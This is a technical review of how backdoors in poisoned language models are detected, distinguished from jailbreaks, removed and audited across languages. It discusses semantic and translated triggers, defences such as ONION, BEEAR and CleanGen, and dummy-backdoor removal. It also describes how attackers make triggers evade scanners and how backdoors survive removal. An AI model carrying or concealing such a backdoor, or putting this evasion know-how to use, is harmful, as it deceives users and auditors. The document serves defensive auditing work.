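Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fixed strings at the start of the prompt, and they warn that other kinds of trigger may escape detection. Suppose the trigger is any request about Joe Biden and the payload is a disparaging answer. The memorised requests may share only his name, and requests that call him "the president" don't include it. The trigger is also part of the request, so the model can't process the two separately. The last step of detection would put "Joe Biden" in front of an unrelated question, such as one about guacamole, which gives the model little reason to disparage him.

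The trigger's position also matters, because the model has to write the request before it can reveal "I like this topic." at the end. Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner doesn't extend to triggers scattered through a prompt or placed at varying positions. An attacker can also stop fragments of the trigger from working by training the model on near-misses, and the scanner would then have to recover the trigger exactly.

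### Searching the vocabulary

A simpler method is to try many tokens and see which ones produce the payload. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to their list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each token in about 150 prompts, placing it where the trigger appeared in training. The planted trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and was among the top three in 17.

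A real auditor wouldn't have the trigger on the list or know where to insert it. The experiment tests whether an auditor could recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. For a one-token trigger such as "pls", searching the whole vocabulary would remove most of that difference. Longer triggers require far more computation, since testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, while testing every ordered pair takes about 86 billion. A wide reach would help, because a single-token search can expose a longer trigger if one of its tokens works alone, as the vertical bar did in Gemma.

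#### Triggers and ordinary jailbreaks

A high-scoring string may also have nothing to do with the backdoor. A jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's safety training, can work on a model that nobody has poisoned. When the payload is answering harmful requests, a jailbreak has the same visible effect as a trigger. In one Qwen3-4B model, 344 other candidates scored higher than the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that adjust a string step by step to make the payload more likely. These methods produced general-purpose jailbreaks and never recovered a planted trigger.

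Testing the string on a clean version of the same model would usually settle the matter, because a jailbreak should work on both versions and a trigger only on the poisoned one. An auditor who has downloaded a suspect model may not have a clean version. For that case, Hughes and colleagues propose a measurement inside the suspect model. They take an internal signal for a behaviour such as refusal and calculate σ, which measures how strongly small changes in the input alter the signal's sensitivity to the model's weights. They then compare σ with and without the candidate string c:

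ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

Planted triggers tended to lower σ more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only strings with an ASR of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The cut-off for ρ is 0.70 in the study's methods but 0.80 in its results. A fair test would fix the cut-off before applying it to new models.

Hughes and colleagues add that a model is suspicious in itself if almost any string can jailbreak it. That is a reason to reject the model, but it is weak evidence of poisoning, since ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

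#### Recovering a class instead of a string

A semantic trigger may have no single string to recover. The Biden backdoor, for example, also fired on phrases for Trump and Obama. These phrases lowered ρ to between 0.14 and 0.22, so the filter treats them all as triggers. An auditor could infer from this that the trigger involves US presidents or prominent politicians, which is enough to reject the model, but could not tell which one the attacker was targeting.

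### Defences against translated triggers

He and colleagues tested four defences on the BLOOM model with poisoned Spanish and Indonesian data:

- **ONION** is the filter for improbable words that hardly affected CL-Attack.
- **Clean fine-tuning** trains the model further on 6,000 ordinary examples, 500 in each language.
- **BEEAR** searches for a change in the model's activations that produces bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change.
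- **CleanGen** compares the model's choice of each token with that of a reference model and replaces tokens that the suspect model finds far more likely.

The table shows how often the translated trigger produced the insult. It omits German, Japanese, Korean and Thai, for which the rate stayed below 9% throughout.

| Language | No defence | ONION | Clean fine-tuning | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
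| Spanish (poisoned) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| English | 95.0% | 73.5% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| French | 98.7% | 51.3% | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 96.3% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Chinese | 92.3% | – | 58.8% | 91.7% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 46.8% | 37.2% | 3.3% |
| Mean of all twelve | 61.6% | 51.9% (without Chinese) | 53.9% | 54.7% |

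Over the eleven languages in its average, ONION lowers the undefended average of 58.8% by 6.9 percentage points, less than either of the other two defenses lowers the full average. It seems to have the largest effect of the three only because its average leaves out Chinese. English and French account for about 90% of the drop, and ONION made no difference in Spanish, Indonesian, Portuguese or Russian, so a developer who tried it only in English and French would greatly overestimate its effect.

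ONION's weakness against this trigger is unsurprising, because "I like this topic." consists of common words in a normal order. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compared triggers in a Llama 2 model backdoored to give rude answers. ONION cut the attack success rate from 83.5% to 29.4% when the trigger was the rare string "cf", but only from 96.3% to 80.6% when it was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie."

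The differences between languages are harder to explain. The language model that ONION relies on may work better in some languages than in others. The trigger's reach could also matter. If ONION deletes one word of the trigger, the rest may still activate the backdoor in Spanish, where the model trained on the sentence, but not in French, where the backdoor depends on transfer. Measuring the ASR after deleting each word in turn would test this. In GPT-4o, where transfer is much stronger, the average ASR after applying ONION was still 89.3% with French poisoning and 82.9% with Chinese poisoning.

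BEEAR almost eliminated the insult in Russian while leaving it at 100% in Spanish and Indonesian. A defence can therefore reduce a backdoor's transfer to another language without weakening the backdoor in the language where the attacker planted it.

#### CleanGen and its reference model

CleanGen reduced the rate of the insult to 0.0% in every language. It examines the model's output, so a trigger that works across wordings and languages gives the attacker no advantage against it. It needs a reference model without the same backdoor. He et al. trained one on clean data, and point out that a developer who already has a clean model has little reason to use the suspect one.

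They also tried a reference model with a backdoor of its own, which made it refuse in English after "I like this topic." The insults disappeared, but the combined system refused 60.8% of the requests with that trigger. If both models had learned the same payload, CleanGen would probably let it through, because both would give it a high probability.

### Rewording and translating the input

Rewriting requests before they reach the model is a natural defence, but its effect depends on whether the trigger is part of what the user wants to say. A faithful rewrite can drop a stray string, but it can't drop the subject of the question. The likely effects on different triggers are:

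| Trigger | What a faithful rewrite would do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "cf" in the middle of a sentence | Delete it as a typing error, or copy it as an abbreviation | Works if the rewriter deletes it |
| "I like this topic." | Drop it or reword it | Works if the sentence disappears; otherwise depends on the backdoor's reach |
| Any request about Joe Biden | Keep Biden as the subject | Fails |
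| Gen-Z slang | Replace it, if the instruction is to write formally | Should mostly work |
| Any request in German | Keep the German, unless the defence translates it | Works only with translation |

Translating a request into another language and back might turn "I like this topic." into "I like this subject.", which would defeat a backdoor that needs the exact characters. Such a change would do little against a backdoor that responds to the sentence's meaning or to any added remark. A name such as "James Bond" should stay the same. Translation in one direction should remove a trigger based on language, but Zheng and colleagues' defence against CL-Attack was only partly successful, which suggests that traces can remain.

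One-way translation can also make a backdoor more likely to fire. Suppose a company runs the poisoned BLOOM model and translates all requests into English first. A German request ending in "Ich mag dieses Thema." would never have produced the insult, but its English translation would do so about 95% of the time. Translating Spanish requests into German would have the opposite effect, but the answers would be worse because the model is so poor at German.

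An auditor could also look for backdoors by rewording a request and comparing the answers to the two versions. A backdoor that needs the exact string would show up as a sudden change in behaviour. The comparison is least useful for wide backdoors, which would often fire on both versions and leave no difference to notice. Random search is most useful for these backdoors.

### When removing one backdoor weakens another

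A defender who can't find an attacker's trigger may still be able to weaken the backdoor by planting a second one and removing it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" in models that might already contain an attacker's. Both backdoors made the model answer harmful requests. The researchers then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic" and tested whether the attacker's trigger, which they had left out of this training, still worked.

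These are the ASRs of the attacker's trigger in Llama-3.1-8B, measured on 99 harmful requests:

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Ordinary refusal training | Planting and removing "BadMagic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of random letters | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| A particular sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Ordinary refusal training explains part of the drop, especially for the sentence-structure trigger, but not most of it for the other two triggers. The models' helpfulness scores rose slightly. BEEAR, by comparison, cut the attack success rate of the random-letter trigger to 8.1% but lowered the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

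The method can remove a backdoor that the dummy trigger barely activates, so the two triggers don't need to resemble each other. Before the defenders planted anything, the model trained with random letters gave harmful answers to 33.3% of requests containing "BadMagic", against a base rate of 5.1%. The reach of "BadMagic" there was (33.3 − 5.1) / (83.8 − 5.1) = 0.36. In the model trained on sentence structure, the rate was only 5.1% with "BadMagic", against a base rate of 3.0%, and the defence still worked.

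More likely, the two backdoors share a mechanism for producing the payload. Iwahana and colleagues compared how each trigger shifts the model's activations. The shifts from different kinds of trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 (1 means the same direction) from the middle layers onwards. Similar answers alone don't seem to explain this, because in 16 cases where two triggers and a jailbreak led to nearly the same answer, the triggers' shifts resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak's.

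#### Does the payload have to match?

Removing the dummy backdoor barely affected the attacker's backdoor when the dummy made the model output "You are stupid" and the attacker's made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the defender needs to know what kind of behaviour to expect.

Kim and Lee got a different result by mixing four triggers of their own, such as "mn", into instruction tuning, each followed by a fixed string of nonsense words. They then used just 128 clean examples to train the model to prefer normal answers after these triggers. In Llama 2, this cut the rate of an attacker's rude answers from between 83.5% and 96.3% to less than 1% for all four kinds of trigger they tested, even though nonsense and rudeness are quite different payloads. In Qwen3-8B, the rates also fell below 1%, but the share of ordinary requests it answered properly dropped by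 one to six percentage points.

So a matching payload isn't always necessary. Kim and Lee used several dummy triggers and penalised the triggers' payloads directly, which may have taught the model a more general rule against sudden changes of behaviour. Rude answers may also be easier to suppress than answers to harmful requests. Running both methods on the same attack would show whether the method or the payload explains the different results.

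*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing one backdoor can also disable some others. The researchers planted eight backdoors in Llama and Qwen models, with payloads such as switching to French, writing in capitals, or producing "MY NAME IS BOB". They then removed one by training on text in which its trigger was followed by a normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that change capitalisation also stopped the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost intact. Backdoors that produce fixed phrases mostly survived the removal of others. Training on clean text without triggers had no such effect, so simple forgetting doesn't explain the result.

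To measure how alike two removals are, Bouger and colleagues calculated how much each removal changes the activations of every component of the model, and added up the differences:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + ...

Here a and b are the sizes of the changes that the two removals cause in each component. A backdoor usually survived until the distance fell below a threshold and then weakened sharply. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was about 0.9. A defender can't calculate this distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires first removing that backdoor and testing with its trigger.

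Similar triggers may explain part of the carry-over. All eight triggers were three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", so the models may have learned only to ignore odd groups of words. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, although removing the owl backdoor did weaken the French one. They suggest the choice of payloads limited the transfer, since the two backdoors may never have been closely linked.

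#### Checking that the backdoor is gone

If a backdoor also fires on cues similar to its trigger, a failed removal can look successful. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can learn through adversarial training to ignore similar cues and still react to the trigger itself, so testing more trigger fragments may not help much.

A better check would plant two known backdoors with different triggers, remove only one, and test the other. If the second still works, an attacker's backdoor may well still work too. Iwahana and colleagues ran a similar test with three attacker's backdoors in the same model. Removing the dummy backdoor cut all three to about 4% or less in each of three model families. Good results on known backdoors are still only indirect evidence about an unknown one, especially if its payload differs.

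### What a multilingual audit would have to include

An audit has to cover every language in the training data and every language that users may write in, and report the results for each separately. Testing the poisoned BLOOM model only in German, Korean and Thai would have shown insult rates of at most 2%, although the model answered every Spanish prompt that contained the trigger with an insult. Small languages need as much testing as large ones, since a backdoor planted in Thai hardly transferred to other languages in GPT-3.5-turbo.

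The auditor should try each suspicious cue in its original form, in translation, and in the local script. Gemma's response to "cf" in Hindi text almost disappeared when the string was written in Devanagari. The auditor should also test prompts with no added cue, because the language itself may be the trigger. Some of these prompts should mix languages in several orders, because a backdoor like CL-Attack's fires on only one order.

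Finding suspicious cues in the first place is harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner could start the user's message with a common word from each language, to make the model more likely to output poisoned examples in that language. This is worth testing on a model poisoned in two languages, with the trigger at the end of the request.

Scoring also has to work across languages. Llama 3 often translated the insult, so a search for the English phrase missed it. For refusals, the auditor needs a base rate in each language, since a model may refuse requests it doesn't understand. The auditor also has to translate the unrelated control sentence, such as "We sold that house.", into each language.

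All this is practical if the auditor works in two stages. The first stage, trying 100 cues in twelve languages on 20 requests each, takes 24,000 runs. A cue that fires half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of never firing in 20 attempts, but one that fires 10% of the time has a 12% chance of being missed. In the second stage, the auditor can retest anything suspicious on 300 requests. After any attempt at removal, the auditor has to repeat the whole audit in every language, starting with the one where the backdoor was strongest.
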